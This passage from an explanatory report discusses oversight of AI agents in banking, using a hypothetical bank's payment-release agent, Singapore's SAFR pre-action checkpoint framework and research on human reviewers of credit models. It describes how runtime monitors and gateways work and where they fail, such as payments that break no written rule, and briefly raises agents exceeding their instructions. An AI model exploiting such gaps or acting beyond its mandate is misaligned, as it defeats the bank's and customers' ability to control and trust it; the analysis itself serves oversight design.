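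Norbury's release agent belongs at T4. Its €2,000 limit and the proposed stop after 20 releases in a row are the right kind of controls, and EU rules already require similar ones for trading algorithms. However, the agent lacks a way to undo a mistake.

One solution is to delay the action, for example by holding each payment for 30 minutes after the agent releases it so that staff can still cancel it. In the drill, staff took 25 minutes to suspend a faulty copy on a Tuesday, so the delay would have stopped every wrongly released payment. Over the weekend, when they took 62 hours, it would have stopped only the last two or so out of about 260. The delay helps only while someone is watching, and it makes every customer with a genuine payment wait another half-hour.

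Another option is to let the agent take only actions that can be reversed. It could keep a payment on hold or ask the customer to confirm it, while a person decides whether to release it. Ravi Menon, the former head of Singapore's central bank, recommends something similar. The Business Times' *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (2026) reports him saying in November that users should never give an agent standing access where it could do irreversible damage, and that an agent should be given more autonomy step by step, based on its record. Holding a payment can also cause harm, for example if the customer is due to complete a house purchase that afternoon, so each hold needs a time limit after which a person must review it.

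The bank should also decide beforehand what state the system will be left in when staff use the stop function, and rehearse stopping it. If staff switch off an agent halfway through a transfer between two accounts, the money may have left one without reaching the other.

### Singapore's checkpoint before each action

On 3 July 2026, Singapore's MAS and a group of companies published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for safeguards that work while an AI agent is operating. SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution because agents increasingly act at a speed "beyond practical human intervention", according to MAS's announcement, reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026).

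Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes four components, which would work like this at Norbury. The release agent proposes to send a held payment of €1,400 to someone the customer has never paid before. It fills in a structured record of the proposed action, the reason for it and the evidence. The system checks that the agent is registered and looks up the relevant rules in the bank's controls repository. These might allow the agent to release up to €2,000, but no more than €1,000 to a new recipient. A "disposition engine" compares the proposed action with the rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate to a person, execute automatically, or observe. It escalates this payment because €1,400 is over the limit for a new recipient. The decision is recorded in an audit log that nobody can edit unnoticed.

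"Observe" means the action goes ahead but the system flags it for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore. The same report explains that a bank can build the checks into the agent or run them as a gateway that intercepts an existing agent's calls to other systems. The gateway seems safer for an agent bought from a supplier, because the bank doesn't depend on the agent to report its own plans.

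SAFR creates no duties. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and doesn't anticipate any. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* reports that the published use cases come from companies that helped to develop SAFR, such as Mastercard, Visa and OCBC. The use cases are evidence that firms can build such checkpoints, but much weaker evidence that the checkpoints prevent losses. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that by October MAS had also released an open-source version of SAFR for firms to experiment with.

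The design has two limits that a bank should plan for. The engine can only apply rules that someone has written, so a €900 payment to a criminal passes if it breaks none of them. Escalation also sends the case to a person, which brings back the problems of ordinary review. If the rules escalated 20 of Norbury's 100 held payments a day, a fraud analyst would need four hours to give each one 12 minutes. An analyst with only one hour would have three minutes for each, and would soon be releasing payments without reviewing them properly.

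Oversight is harder when the agent belongs to the customer. On 19 November, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers not to give agents the login details for their financial accounts, because the bank can't tell whether an agent is following the customer's instructions (The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). MAS is developing a "know your agent" protocol to show a bank whom an agent represents and what it may do. In a planned trial of corporate treasury agents, the company will set the agent's mandate and the bank will set the controls, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. Chia also asked who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions, but left the question open.

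### Should the reviewer be there at all?

Ben Green, who ran the earlier experiment on loan estimates with Yiling Chen, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. In his view, the policies then legitimise flawed systems, because officials can point to the human reviewer whenever someone questions the algorithm. Green would have an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then let the public review that justification before going ahead.

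Norbury closely fits his description. Until the bank ran its test, the assurance that "an officer reviews every recommendation" had probably kept several people from asking whether the model should be deciding these loans.

But Green was writing about governments, and no public body votes on a private bank's credit model. A board or supervisor could approve the model instead, but a business case is as easy to write as an oversight policy and may get as little scrutiny. A justification made in advance also can't anticipate errors that appear in a feed's income data two years later, so someone still has to be monitoring the system when that happens. Green's demand for evidence still holds despite these objections, and it is the part a bank can adopt immediately.

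Others defend human review even where it doesn't make decisions more accurate. In *Humans in the Loop*, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) point out that besides correcting errors, people in automated systems can justify a decision, answer for it, or treat the person affected with respect. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) argue, mainly about criminal trials, that those who judge should be people who could themselves be judged. A loan officer, unlike a scoring model, may need a mortgage one day. It would matter to the electrician that she could show someone her tax return and get an answer, even if she was still refused.

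This is a good argument for review by an employee who hears her appeal and has the power to reverse the refusal. She gets none of these benefits from an officer who clicks "confirm" before the letter goes out, since she never speaks to him and he can't explain the decision. The savings-bank experiment with investment advice is also a warning that firms can spend little to make customers feel they are being treated as people.

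Others would remove the reviewer wherever review lowers accuracy. Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, suggests that people may be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 companies that used a test to screen job applicants, and found that the more often managers went against its recommendations, the worse their hires were. At Norbury, dropping review would prevent 11.5 mistakes a month and free 50 hours. Keeping it for the sake of dignity means that, in 19 cases a month, the people affected get a worse outcome than the sound recommendation would have given them.

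The figures are less decisive than they look, because they describe officers who had three minutes and no tax return on the screen. Officers who reached the pass mark would leave 44 mistakes, compared with 50 without review. All mistakes also count equally in the figures, and the conclusion reverses if a missed error does more than about 2.5 times the harm of a false override. Norbury knows its model's error rate only because two underwriters still read files properly. Without people who can do that, it could not tell whether the model had become worse.

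Norbury should fix the screens and the workload, then test the officers again, before it decides whether to keep having them review every decision. If they still do more harm than good, the bank should stop requiring their signature before a letter goes out and move those hours to appeals, random checks and phone calls. It would also have to tell applicants that a machine made the decision, which is nearly true already because the officers' catch rate is only 15%.
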